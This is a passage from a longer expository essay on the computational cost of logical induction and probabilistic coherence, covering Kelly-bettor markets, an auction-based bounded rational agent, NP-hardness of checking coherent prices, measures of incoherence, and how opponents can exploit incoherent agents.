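Logical induction is slow partly because its traders can submit almost any continuous order, so the program has to search for prices that suit all of them. If every trader follows the same simple betting rule, a short formula gives the price. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market whose traders all follow a rule that John Kelly published in 1956.

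### Kelly bettors

Someone who thinks a 50-cent ticket is worth 60 cents would maximize their expected profit by spending everything they have on it, but a few such bets would probably ruin them. A Kelly bettor instead maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth. If the ticket costs m dollars and the bettor gives the event a probability p above m, the rule is to stake this fraction of their wealth:

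(p − m)/(1 − m)

If p is below m, the bettor stakes a fraction (m − p)/m against the event. Over a long series of bets, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone with the same beliefs who stakes different amounts.

When everyone follows this rule and ignores the effect of their own orders on the price, supply and demand balance at

m = Σᵢ wᵢpᵢ

where wᵢ is bettor i's share of all the money and pᵢ is that bettor's probability. The price is the average belief, weighted by wealth.

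*Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) gives an example with two bettors. Bob thinks the home team has an 80% chance of winning a basketball game, and Alice thinks it has a 50% chance. Each has $50, so a ticket on the home team costs 65 cents. Bob stakes 3/7 of his money on the home team, and Alice stakes 3/13 of hers against it.

| | Bob | Alice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | $21.43 | $11.54 | $32.97 |
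| Money if the home team wins | $61.54 | $38.46 | $100 |
| Money if the home team loses | $28.57 | $71.43 | $100 |

Suppose an observer initially thinks Bob's and Alice's forecasts are equally likely to be right. After a home win, Bayes' rule raises the probability that Bob's is right to 0.5 × 0.8/0.65, or 61.5%, which is also Bob's new share of the money. The two always match exactly, because a bettor's wealth changes by a factor of pᵢ/m if the event happens and (1 − pᵢ)/(1 − m) if it doesn't, just as the probability of a hypothesis does under Bayes' rule. Even if Bob and Alice keep their forecasts for the next game, the price will rise to 68.5 cents after a home win or fall to 58.6 cents after a loss.

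With k bettors, setting the price takes k multiplications and updating everyone's wealth takes about k more. The total computation is linear in the number of bettors, not counting the computation they use to form their beliefs.

The price is also nearly as accurate as the best bettor. A forecast's log loss is ln(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that the market's total log loss exceeds bettor i's by at most ln(1/wᵢ), where wᵢ is the bettor's starting share of the total wealth, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. This is because a bettor whose total loss is D lower than the market's has multiplied its wealth by e^D, and its share can't exceed 1. With a thousand equally rich bettors, the difference is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, however many rounds they play.

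By the same argument, none of those bettors can ever multiply their money more than a thousandfold. The Kelly market has a fixed list of bettors, and each question is answered before the next round. A logical inductor also limits what each trader can make, but it does so for every polynomial-time trader and for questions that may stay open indefinitely.

### When the best bettor changes

In one simulation, Beygelzimer and colleagues gave 100 bettors equal wealth and fixed, random beliefs about the probability of an event. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those who gave it a probability of about 2/3. The market price had therefore adjusted to past outcomes even though no bettor had updated their beliefs.

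This kind of learning can be slow to reverse. Suppose Bob always gives rain an 80% chance and Alice always gives it 20%, and it rains on 80 of the first 100 days. Bob then has 4⁶⁰ (about 10³⁶) times as much money as Alice. If the climate changes so that it rains on only one day in five, the price will stay near 80 cents for almost 100 more days.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies which investors keep their money in such markets. A Bayesian investor with a finite list of models that includes the true one will eventually take almost all the wealth from an investor whose regret grows logarithmically or faster over time. But if the true model is missing from the list, the Bayesian loses out to any investor whose average regret goes to zero, however small the error in the nearest model. For changing conditions, the paper proposes a modified Bayes'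 rule that keeps the weight on every model large enough to recover.

Bettors can also protect themselves by staking less. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is equivalent to making a full Kelly bet with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, a weighted average of the bettor's probability p and the market price m. Bettors often have good reason to defer to the crowd. In the online contest ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

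The price formula becomes more complicated if bettors change their minds before a bet pays out. If Bob lowers his forecast to 50% after the first quarter, the price falls to 50 cents, and his cash and tickets are worth $45.05 in total. Beuoy shows that when there are many outcomes and earlier bets are still open, the new prices are an eigenvector of a matrix built from the bettors' beliefs and holdings, meaning a list of numbers that the matrix leaves unchanged. Standard linear algebra finds this eigenvector in time polynomial in the number of outcomes, but in a market on combinations of events, the number of outcomes is exponential in the number of events.

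### Auctioning each decision

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that uses an auction to make decisions. The agent faces a series of choices. Each time, it picks an option and estimates the reward in advance, then learns only the reward of the option it took, which is between $0 and $1. It gets advice from programs called hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward.

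In every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

The allowance can be 1/(ni²) dollars for hypothesis i in round n, starting in round i + 1. The total paid out per round shrinks towards zero, but the total each hypothesis receives grows without limit, so a run of bad luck can't exclude it permanently.

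*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces the idea of running an agent as a market to John Holland's learning classifier systems and Eric Baum's Hayek machine. In the Hayek machine, small programs bid for the right to act, and the winner pays the previous owner, so a program can profit by leaving things in a state that others will pay for. By contrast, Oesterheld and colleagues' auction rewards a hypothesis only for the current round.

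Suppose that in each round the agent can take either 60 cents or a ticket that pays $1 if some remote binary digit of π is a 1. Hypothesis 1 recommends the 60 cents and promises that amount, while Hypothesis 2 recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents. If nobody can predict the digits, the ticket is worth 50 cents. Hypothesis 2 has to bid more than 60 cents to win, so it loses at least 10 cents per win on average. Its allowance over the first million rounds totals about $3.22, enough for at most about 32 wins on average. In almost all the remaining rounds, the agent takes the 60 cents.

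If the sure payment were only 40 cents, a hypothesis that recommended the ticket and promised 49 cents would make a cent on average whenever it won. It could keep outbidding the sure payment, and the agent would learn to take the ticket.

### The rationality criterion

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the agent's average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
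- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by taking the options it recommends. In the rounds where the agent rejects the hypothesis, the total shortfall of rewards below promises in those tests must grow without limit.

An agent could avoid overestimating by always estimating zero, but it would then reject every promise of a positive reward without good reason. If it always estimated $1 instead, it would reject no promises but would usually overestimate.

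The auction meets both conditions. No hypothesis can spend more than it has, so the total of the winning bids can exceed the total rewards by at most the allowances the agent has paid out. Those allowances come to less than $24 over the first million rounds, or about 0.0024 cents a round. The agent rejects a hypothesis only when the hypothesis can't afford to bid what it promises. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so the agent can keep rejecting it only if its losses also grow without limit.

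Suppose an efficient program can find an option in each round that is sure to pay at least a known amount. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises that amount never loses money, so the criterion requires the agent's average reward to eventually be at least as high. An agent that can always decline to bet therefore won't lose money on average to Dutch books in the long run.

The theory also handles choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose the agent can take 50 cents, or a box that contains $1 only if the agent's program takes the 50 cents. An agent that knew every logical truth would know which option it was going to choose, and would then prefer the other one. The auction agent learns to take the 50 cents, because taking the box always pays nothing.

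### The running time

Suppose the hypotheses are all the programs that run in time O(g(t)), meaning at most a constant multiple of g(t) in round t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can cover all of them in time O(g(t)q(t)), where g grows at least as fast as log t and q is any function that grows without limit, however slowly, and can itself be computed in O(g(t)) time. If g(t) is t², for example, the agent could run in time proportional to t² log log t. With base-2 logarithms, the extra factor of log log t is still below 6 after 10¹⁸ rounds.

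The agent achieves this by starting with a few hypotheses and adding others very gradually. In each round, it runs its current hypotheses and finds the highest bid. The more slowly q grows, the longer the agent may take to consider a useful hypothesis.

The extra factor can't be removed altogether. If the agent ran in time O(g(t)), a hypothesis could simulate it, recommend an option the agent was not about to take, and promise $1, which would exceed the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below $1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis and would fail the coverage condition. This argument requires only that infinitely many rounds have at least two options and an estimate below $1. A similar argument shows that a polynomial-time trader can exploit any market whose prices it has time to compute.

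Between a trading program and a market, whichever can simulate the other has the advantage. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows that for any fixed trading program, there is a price path on which every position it takes loses money. For example, if the program buys one share at $100, the price can fall to $90. If the program then switches to being short one share, the price can rise to $99, bringing the total loss to $19.

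### What the cheap designs leave out

The auction agent sells only the right to make the current decision, and an auction is enough when there is only one thing to sell. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that with several divisible goods, demand for one can depend on the prices of the others, and computing an equilibrium is often intractable. Because the auction agent learns the reward before the next round, it also needs no equivalent of logical induction's Budgeter, which checks open bets against every plausible world.

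Coherence depends on the connections between tickets that these designs avoid. If every Kelly bettor made the racecourse agent's mistake with the three related tickets, the market would post the same incoherent prices. In logical induction, a trader that compared the prices would correct them, but a Kelly bettor only states a probability for each ticket. If these probabilities depended on the current prices of other tickets, finding the market's prices would again require searching for a fixed point.

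If every bettor is coherent, the market is too, because a weighted average of coherent prices is coherent. But each bettor must then do the hard work of making its own prices coherent, which logical induction doesn't require of its traders. *Market Logic I* attributes its market's coherence to the tickets offered on every combination of sentences using "and", "or" and "not", a design that builds in classical logic. An earlier draft of the theory instead let traders exchange certain sets of tickets for others at fixed rates.

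The auction agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes, so it doesn't assign probabilities to claims. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could provide the kind of coherence logical inductors have.

Their criterion also concerns only averages, so it allows unlimited total losses. Suppose the agent chooses in every round between 60 cents and a worthless ticket, and hypothesis 2 always promises 90 cents from the ticket. Whenever hypothesis 2's savings pass 60 cents, it outbids hypothesis 1 and the agent gets nothing. This happens five times in the first million rounds, and each further time takes about eleven times as many rounds as the one before. The average loss goes to zero, but a bookie who sold the agent these tickets for 60 cents each would eventually make any amount of money without risk, which no efficient trader can do to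 a logical inductor.

Any agent that covers hypothesis 2 must keep making this mistake, because it can test a promise only by acting on it. A logical inductor can test its traders without making such mistakes, because the published proofs show how every trader's bets would have turned out.

### Every logical inductor as a market

The known algorithm for logical induction simulates a market, but another program might meet the logical induction criterion without simulating one. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* gives a short proof that the prices of any logical inductor are also the prices of some market that contains every polynomial-time trader.

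The proof adds a balancing trader who takes the other side of everyone else's orders. If the inductor prices φ at 60 cents and another trader wants to buy 0.2 shares, the balancing trader sells 0.2 shares. This makes supply equal demand at any prices, as long as the balancing trader can cover its losses, which equal the other traders' gains. If nobody can exploit the prices and the other traders' budgets have a finite total, those gains have a limit, and the balancing trader can cover them with a large enough budget. If someone could exploit the prices, the balancing trader would eventually run out of money.

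This doesn't reduce the computation needed to find the prices, because the balancing trader's strategy is defined using prices that are already known. It also doesn't show that every program for logical induction must simulate traders.

### Prices from an oracle

*Bounded oracle induction* is a variant that avoids the hard computations by assuming access to a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that can determine whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above or below a given number, even if the program calls the oracle. When the probability is exactly that number, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents contradictions.

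The market's prices are a probability distribution over worlds, here strings of 0s and 1s up to a fixed length, so they are coherent every day. To draw a world from this distribution, the program usually picks a trader at random and gets a condition from it, such as "the third bit is 1". It then draws a world from the same distribution, restricted to worlds that meet the condition, but ignores the condition if the trader might have exceeded its budget. This defines the distribution in terms of itself, and the oracle supplies a consistent solution.

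The traders' payoffs have the same form as a Kelly bettor's. Each trader divides $1 among the possible worlds, and if x is the true world, the trader receives its own probability for x divided by the market's probability for x. For example, a trader who bets everything on a condition to which the market gives a 25% probability gets $4 if the condition holds and nothing otherwise.

No trader that runs within the chosen time limit can exploit these prices, but it is still a conjecture that all of logical induction's other guarantees carry over. The oracle also checks which worlds are plausible. To find out whether a formula with n variables has a solution, a program can try one random assignment and output 1 if it works. The probability of a 1 is at least 2⁻ⁿ if the formula has a solution and zero if it doesn't, so the oracle can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the probability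 is above 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹. A fast oracle would therefore make it possible to solve every problem in NP quickly.

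## Approximate coherence: what is cheap, what is hard and how to measure the gap

The market with an oracle keeps its prices coherent by computing them all from one probability distribution over worlds. An ordinary program can do the same quickly if it can choose the distribution.

### Coherent prices at almost no cost

The simplest program of this kind fixes one world, such as the one where none of n events happen, and prices each formula at $1 if it is true in that world and $0 otherwise. Evaluating a formula in a given world takes about as many steps as the formula has symbols. No Dutch book can work against these prices, because every bet breaks even in the chosen world.

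A more sensible program draws 1,000 worlds by flipping coins, keeps the list, and prices each formula at the share of listed worlds in which it is true. Suppose it rains on Monday in 496 of the worlds, on Tuesday in 511, and on both days in 250. Then it rains on at least one of the days in 757. The four prices are 49.6, 51.1, 25.0 and 75.7 cents. They contain sampling error, but they are exactly consistent with one another, as any prices computed from the same list would be. If the program drew a fresh sample for each quote, its prices could be inconsistent.

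These prices can still be very bad. A formula that is true in none of the 1,000 worlds has a price of zero, so an operator who used the list would give away tickets that might pay out. An operator could also post the opening prices of an LMSR and never change them. Those prices would stay coherent, but anyone who knew the outcome could win unlimited money from the operator.

Neither trick works for arithmetic, where a world has to make every theorem true and no program can compute such a world. No program can compute coherent prices for all arithmetical sentences either. If one could, a second program could compute a world by going through the sentences in order and keeping each sentence or its negation, whichever was more likely given the choices so far.

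### Prices that have to respect evidence

Coherence becomes computationally hard when the prices must also agree with something the agent did not choose. Suppose the agent learns that a formula F is true, so that F must be priced at $1. If its new prices are coherent, they can be used to find a world in which F holds by fixing the outcome of one event at a time, as with conditional probabilities in a Bayesian network. An agent that could coherently adjust its prices to every satisfiable F in polynomial time could therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

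The agent with 1,000 worlds could try deleting those in which F is false, but if F is true in only one world in a million, the agent will probably have none left. Approximating conditional prices doesn't help in general, since they are NP-hard to estimate even to within 49 cents. Large holdings in an LMSR market constrain its prices much as evidence does.

### Checking a list of prices

An agent may already have opinions from many sources and want to know whether they are coherent. Nils Nilsson, an artificial intelligence researcher, posed this problem in 1986. In his example, A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3, and the question is whether "if A then B" can have probability 0.6. It can't, because A and B occur together with probability at most 0.3, which leaves a probability of at least 0.5 that A occurs without B. "If A then B" is false in those cases, so its probability is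 at most 0.5.

For a longer list, let πⱼ be the unknown probability of world j. Prices p₁, …, pₘ for formulas φ₁, …, φₘ are coherent if these conditions have a solution:

- πⱼ ≥ 0 for every world j
- Σⱼ πⱼ = 1
- Σ πⱼ = pᵢ for each i, adding over the worlds in which φᵢ is true

This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve routinely. But with n events it has 2ⁿ unknowns.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, proved that deciding whether a set of prices is coherent is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because any solvable linear program with m + 1 equations has a solution in which at most m + 1 unknowns are above zero. If 100 prices on fifty events are coherent, then some weighted list of at most 101 worlds, out of about 1.1 quadrillion, produces them exactly, and anyone given the list can check it quickly. Any coherent set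 of prices could therefore have come from an agent much like the one with 1,000 worlds, but finding the right worlds is hard.

The problem is NP-hard because, when every price is $1, it amounts to asking whether all the formulas can be true together. Georgakopoulos and colleagues also proved it NP-hard for conditions on at most two events each, although a fast algorithm can tell whether such conditions can all hold. Their proof turns the map-colouring problem into a price list:

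- "France is red", "France is green" and "France is blue" cost a third of a dollar each, and likewise for every other country.
- "France is not both red and green" costs $1, and likewise for every other pair of colours.
- "France and Spain are not both red" costs $1, and likewise for every colour and every border.

A country's three colours are mutually exclusive and their prices add up to $1, so each country has exactly one colour in every world with positive probability. Any such world is a legal colouring. Conversely, if the map has a legal colouring, rotating the three colours gives two more, and assigning each of the three colourings a probability of 1/3 produces all the prices. The list is therefore coherent exactly when the map can be legally coloured with three colours. Requiring every country to have a colour would normally take a condition on three events, but here the prices of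 a third of a dollar guarantee it. Almost the same proof shows that checking a list of conditional probabilities is NP-complete.

Loops in the links between events make it hard to check whether prices are coherent. If each ticket concerns at most two events and the links form a tree, a program can check the prices in polynomial time. Prices for neighbouring days in a fifty-day weather forecast are an easy case because the links form a chain, which is a kind of tree.

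For the general problem, Georgakopoulos and colleagues suggest searching for a Dutch book instead of a distribution. A program proposes a bundle of bets, and a solver looks for the world in which the agent does best on them. If the agent loses even in that world, the bundle is a Dutch book. Otherwise, the program uses that world to improve its next proposal. About m² log m rounds are enough for m prices. The solver's task, finding the world that satisfies conditions of the greatest total weight, is called MAXSAT. It is NP-hard, but simpler and more familiar as a problem for practical methods. The market maker that Kroer and colleagues built on an integer-programming solver divides the work similarly.

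A Dutch book is harder to check than a list of worlds, because confirming that its bets lose in every world can require searching through the worlds.

### Three tickets that pass every pairwise test

Let A, B and C be events, and suppose an agent prices the tickets "A differs from B", "B differs from C" and "A differs from C" at $1 each. A ticket pays if exactly one of its two events happens.

For any two events, the price is coherent, because it is possible that exactly one of them is certain to happen. Any two of the tickets are coherent together as well. If A and C happen and B doesn't, the first two both pay. All three never pay at once:

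| What happens | A differs from B | B differs from C | A differs from C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three events or none | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A is the odd one out | $1 | $0 | $1 | $2 |
| B is the odd one out | $1 | $1 | $0 | $2 |
| C is the odd one out | $0 | $1 | $1 | $2 |

Someone who buys all three tickets pays $3 and receives at most $2. If the tickets all have the same price, the highest coherent price is 66⅔ cents each, which is right if exactly two of the events will happen and each event is equally likely to be the one that doesn't.

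Incoherence is harder to detect in longer loops. Suppose 101 events form a ring, and each pair of neighbours has a ticket, priced at $1, that pays $1 if exactly one of the two events happens. Any 100 of these prices are coherent together, but all 101 tickets can't pay, because a ring of odd length can't alternate between events that happen and events that don't. An agent that checked every group of 100 tickets would find nothing wrong. The relaxed market for pair bets has a similar gap, since its conditions on triples of horses miss contradictions that involve more than three horses.

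In the ring the loss is only $1 on an outlay of $101, but a hidden incoherence can also cause a large loss. Some big networks of events have no short loops, yet no outcome makes much more than half of the linked pairs differ. If every ticket in such a network costs $1, the prices of any small group of tickets are coherent, but someone who buys them all is sure to lose almost half the money.

### How incoherent is a set of prices?

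The dollar size of a Dutch book doesn't measure the fault in the prices, because the bookie can double the sure loss by doubling every bet. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998), in *Two Measures of Incoherence*, divide the sure loss by the money at stake. Each side of a bet puts the most it could lose into escrow. If the agent buys a ticket for 60 cents that pays a dollar, the agent puts up 60 cents and the bookie 40. The *rate of loss* is the agent's sure loss divided by the agent's escrow, and the *rate of profit* is the same loss divided by the bookie's escrow. For each rate, the bookie chooses the bets that make it as high as possible. They applied the idea to testing hypotheses at a fixed significance level.

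*How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999), by the same three statisticians, gives examples with three outcomes, exactly one of which will happen:

| Agent's prices in cents | Tickets the bookie sells | Sure profit | Bookie's escrow | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 50 | All three | 50 cents | $1.50 | 1/3 |
| 60, 70, 20 | All three | 50 cents | $1.50 | 1/3 |
| 60, 70, 20 | The first two | 30 cents | 70 cents | 3/7 |

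With the second set of prices, a bookie who wants the best return doesn't sell the cheap ticket, because selling it ties up 80 cents. The rate of loss, however, is higher when the bookie sells all three tickets, since the agent then loses a third of its money, compared with 3/13 on the first two. Both price lists add up to $1.50 and have the same rate of loss, but the second has a higher rate of profit.

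The choice of denominator also matters in other ways. In the example of the three events, the bookie sells tickets for $1 that never pay more than $1, so he risks nothing and the rate of profit has no limit. Dividing the loss by the total face value of the tickets gives a more useful answer of 1/3, but this measure doesn't increase when the same mistake is repeated. An agent that prices rain at 60 cents and no rain at 50 loses 10 cents on $2 of tickets, or 5%. If it makes the same mistake about ten cities, it loses $1 on $20, which is still 5%. Dividing by the face value of the largest single ticket gives 10% for one city and 100% for ten.

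The other approach is to measure how far the prices are from the nearest coherent ones. *Measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2015) connects the two approaches by giving distance measures a Dutch book interpretation. If no ticket may have a face value above $1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest total change that would make the prices coherent. With rain at 60 cents and no rain at 50, both are 10 cents. If instead the face values may add up to at most $1, the largest sure loss equals the smallest amount by which every price must be allowed to change for the prices to become coherent. In the example, both are 5 cents. Both equalities follow from linear programming duality.

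No measure has every property one might want. De Bona and Finger show that three reasonable requirements are incompatible:

- **Consistency.** The measure is zero exactly when the prices are coherent.
- **Continuity.** A tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the measure.
- **Independence.** Removing a price that plays no part in any minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged.

A horse race shows how independence, continuity and consistency conflict. Suppose "Ada wins" costs 51 cents, "Bolt wins" 50 and "Comet wins" 10. The first two prices already conflict, and Comet's price is compatible with either of them alone, so under independence it must not affect the measure. Now let Ada's price fall towards 50 cents. The conflict between Ada and Bolt shrinks to nothing, so by continuity the measure must approach zero. But at 50, 50 and 10 cents the three tickets together cost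 $1.10, and consistency requires a measure above zero. De Bona and Finger suggest weakening independence, which seems right, since Comet's price contributed to the inconsistency even when Ada's was 51 cents.

### The cost of measuring

Any measure that is zero only for coherent prices is NP-hard to compute, because computing it would solve probabilistic satisfiability. Approximating it can be hard too. In a network of events where every "differs" ticket costs $1, the smallest total change that makes the prices coherent is the number of tickets minus the largest number that can pay together. For the three events above, this is 3 − 2 = 1. Finding that largest number is the maximum cut problem, which is NP-hard to approximate to within 5%, so estimating the total change to within an average of one cent per ticket is also NP-hard.

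Measuring incoherence is easy when the outcomes are few enough to list. Finding the best Dutch book takes little more than sorting the prices when the tickets are on separate outcomes. For tickets on overlapping conditions, a program can compute the measures based on sure loss with a polynomial number of calls to a MAXSAT solver.

### Standards for limited reasoners

Garrabrant and colleagues trace the idea of a weaker coherence for limited reasoners back at least to Good's 1950 work. Hacking proposed another version in 1967. The Dutch book test depends on which worlds count as possible, and Hacking includes every world the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning, even if some are logically impossible.

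By this standard, someone who hasn't calculated a digit of π can price each of the ten possibilities at 10 cents, because all ten are still open. An agent can price the three "differs" tickets at $1 each until it works through the eight combinations of A, B and C. Learning a logical fact rules out worlds, just as seeing that it is raining does.

A lazy agent might pass Hacking's test by never thinking. I. J. Good partly answered this objection in the same year by proving that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. An agent that could rule out worlds with little computation before an important bet, but doesn't, is open to criticism even if its prices pass the test.

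The larger gap in the proposal is that relaxing the rules until someone proves an implication leaves open how to assign probabilities before the proof. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection, and a similar one to requiring coherence only in the limit, which would let a reasoner stay certain of two incompatible claims until a calculation settled them.

### Staffel's case for being less incoherent

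In *Unsettled Thoughts*, Julia Staffel keeps perfect coherence as the usual ideal and argues that limited agents have reason to get closer to it because the benefits come in degrees. For any incoherent set of beliefs, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to make them both more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates this with Joshua, who gives a coin a 20% chance of heads and a 20% chance of tails. His Brier score, which measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared differences between his beliefs and the truth, is 0.68 however the coin lands. If he moves both beliefs to 50%, his score falls steadily to 0.5, and his sure loss falls from 30% of the tickets' face value to zero. The improvement of 0.18 equals the squared distance from (0.2, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), the nearest coherent pair. In general,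 under the Brier score, the squared distance to the nearest coherent beliefs equals the largest gain in accuracy that a change of beliefs can guarantee.

An agent can be less incoherent than another and still be less accurate. Someone who gives heads 90% and tails 20% is closer to coherence than Joshua, but scores 1.45 if the coin lands tails.

Konek's main objection is that Joshua may know something about the coin. Suppose he knows that its chance of heads really is 20%, and has to choose between two options:

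| | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| Option G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is the better choice if the chance of heads is below one third. If Joshua decides using his 20% belief in heads, he chooses G. As that belief moves towards 50%, it passes one third and he switches to F. His belief in tails would have to exceed two thirds for him to choose G on that basis, but on this path it stops at 50%. The change makes him less vulnerable to Dutch books but worse at deciding. He should have kept heads at 20% and raised tails to 80%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.32 instead of a certain 0.5.

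The example is only a limited objection to Staffel, who doesn't offer the theory as advice on how to revise beliefs. But it shows that resistance to Dutch books is a poor measure of how useful beliefs are. Konek remarks that conspiracy theorists and superforecasters may both be perfectly coherent. He proposes measuring practical value by how well beliefs guide choices across many possible decisions. If that measure and the measure of accuracy are similar enough, some path towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both accuracy and practical value.

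Staffel's path towards the nearest coherent beliefs is also hard to compute, since finding those beliefs is NP-hard in general. It is easier for a limited agent to correct its prices whenever it discovers a Dutch book against itself. It can lower the price of each ticket it would overpay for, and raise the price of each ticket it would sell too cheaply, in proportion to the size of the bet on that ticket. If the sure loss is g and the squares of the bets add up to s, a step of the right size lowers the Brier score by at least g²/s in every world. For example, an agent that would pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on rain and 50 cents for a $1 ticket on no rain is sure to lose 10 cents if it buys both. Taking 5 cents off each price lowers its score by 0.005, whether or not it rains.

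### Corrections that cause new trouble

Removing one contradiction can create another. Suppose the same agent also prices "it will be a wet day" at 60 cents, and that this means the same as rain. The correction leaves rain at 55 cents and no rain at 45, so "rain" and "a wet day", which had the same price before, now have different prices. The agent is still better off, because the squared distance to the nearest coherent prices has fallen from 0.0067 to 0.0017. A correction of this kind never increases that distance, however many new contradictions it creates, so the number of contradictions is a bad measure of progress.

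New evidence can change which of two incoherent agents is closer to coherence. In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic imagines two such agents with beliefs about a coin's bias, who toss it once and update by Bayes' rule. With one result of the toss, the agent who started closer to coherence stays closer, but with the other result that agent can end up further away. Neither has made a mistake, so on this measure, which agent counts as more rational depends on luck. Fully coherent agents don't have this problem, because updating keeps them coherent. Babic accepts the Dutch book argument and objects only to the claim that being closer to coherence is better for accuracy's sake.

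His agents' only fault is that their probabilities don't add up to 100%, and he doesn't let them rescale because that would remove the incoherence he is studying. A real agent with this fault could fix it by dividing every number by the total. The objection matters more for contradictions that an agent can't find.

*Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) points out that the standard updating rule is undefined for an incoherent agent. It extends the usual betting argument for that rule to give a target for updating plans that applies whether or not the agent starts out coherent. An earlier result of Schervish and colleagues shows that an incoherent agent can use Bayes' rule without increasing a bookie's best rate of profit. Suppose an agent prices bets on three horses, one of which must win, at 20, 30 and 30 cents, and then has to price a bet on the second horse that is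 called off if the first one wins. Any price between 37.5 and 62.5 cents leaves the bookie's best rate of profit at 25%. Applying Bayes' rule as if the original prices were coherent gives 30/(30 + 30), or 50 cents, which is inside that range.

*The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* raises a more practical objection, that methods of thinking which give better answers often produce more contradictions. One example is a buyer choosing among three automatic cars:

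| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent but ends up with the least safe one. A more sensible buyer chooses the safer car unless the other is at least $1,000 cheaper. This buyer can prefer A to B and B to C, yet prefer C to A because C is $1,200 cheaper, so the preferences run in a circle. Judgments of fact can also be circular. Someone guessing which of two cities is larger can go by the single best clue, such as whether a city is a national capital, or keep checking clues until one city is two ahead. Checking more clues should avoid some mistakes, but it can lead to the conclusion that A is larger than B, B than C, and C than A. Having several methods to choose from adds to the risk of inconsistency, because different methods may give different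 answers to the same question.

The paper argues that this tradeoff is common but not universal, and its examples don't refute Staffel's result. Her guarantee compares one set of beliefs with a corrected version of the same set, whereas the tradeoff is between methods of forming beliefs. Someone could use the better method and then correct any contradictions that turn up. But for an agent with limited time, looking for contradictions leaves less time for gathering evidence. An hour spent on the safety ratings may be more useful than an hour spent making the preferences consistent.

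## Who can exploit an incoherent system: theory and evidence

Contradictions in a set of prices cost money only if somebody finds them and bets on them. A bookie has to search for a Dutch book, just as an agent has to search for its own contradictions, and the search is NP-hard even when each ticket concerns at most two events. An agent whose contradictions are too hard for it to find might therefore be safe from opponents with no more computing power than it has.

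### The bookie's search

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a particular agent's mistakes may be much easier to find. Suppose an agent checks the ring of 101 "differs" tickets in smaller groups. It would miss the contradiction, but a bookie with an identical computer would find it in 101 steps by following the links around the ring.

The bookie also has a smaller task than the agent. An agent that posts a thousand prices has to remove every contradiction among them, while a bookie has to find only one. Many bookies can split the search, and the agent loses if any of them succeeds.

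The agent has some protection because confirming that a bundle of bets wins in every possible world can itself take a long search, and a bookie who skips this check may lose. But a bookie who is right most of the time can accept that risk and still make money.

### A trapdoor

An opponent who knows the right secret doesn't have to search. For example, the smaller factor of 1591 is 37, which is 100101 in binary. The first digit of a binary number is always 1, and so is the last digit of an odd one. An agent that knows only that the factor has six binary digits might therefore charge 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given digit is 1, for each of the four inner digits. Someone who knows the factor can sell the agent tickets on the three inner digits that are 0, buy the ticket on the one that is 1, and make $2.

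A person can factor 1591 by hand, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random primes of 1,024 binary digits each. Suppose the opponent picks two such primes, multiplies them almost instantly on a computer, and shows the agent only the product. The opponent knows the primes, a kind of secret cryptographers call a trapdoor. If the agent prices 1,000 of the smaller prime's inner digits at 50 cents each, the opponent wins all 1,000 bets and makes $500. The opponent can prove every win by revealing the primes, and can then pick two more and bet again.

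These bets are a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense, because arithmetic allows only one pair of factors. The agent lost every bet even though it did nothing wrong by Hacking's standard, since it treated as open only the possibilities it had not ruled out.

Logical induction offers partial protection. If a fixed polynomial-time program generates the primes, some trader in the firm runs the same program and bets on the factors, so the prices eventually match the answers. But if an opponent chooses the primes by flipping coins, no trader in the firm can reproduce them this way, because none of the traders' programs contains the results of those flips.

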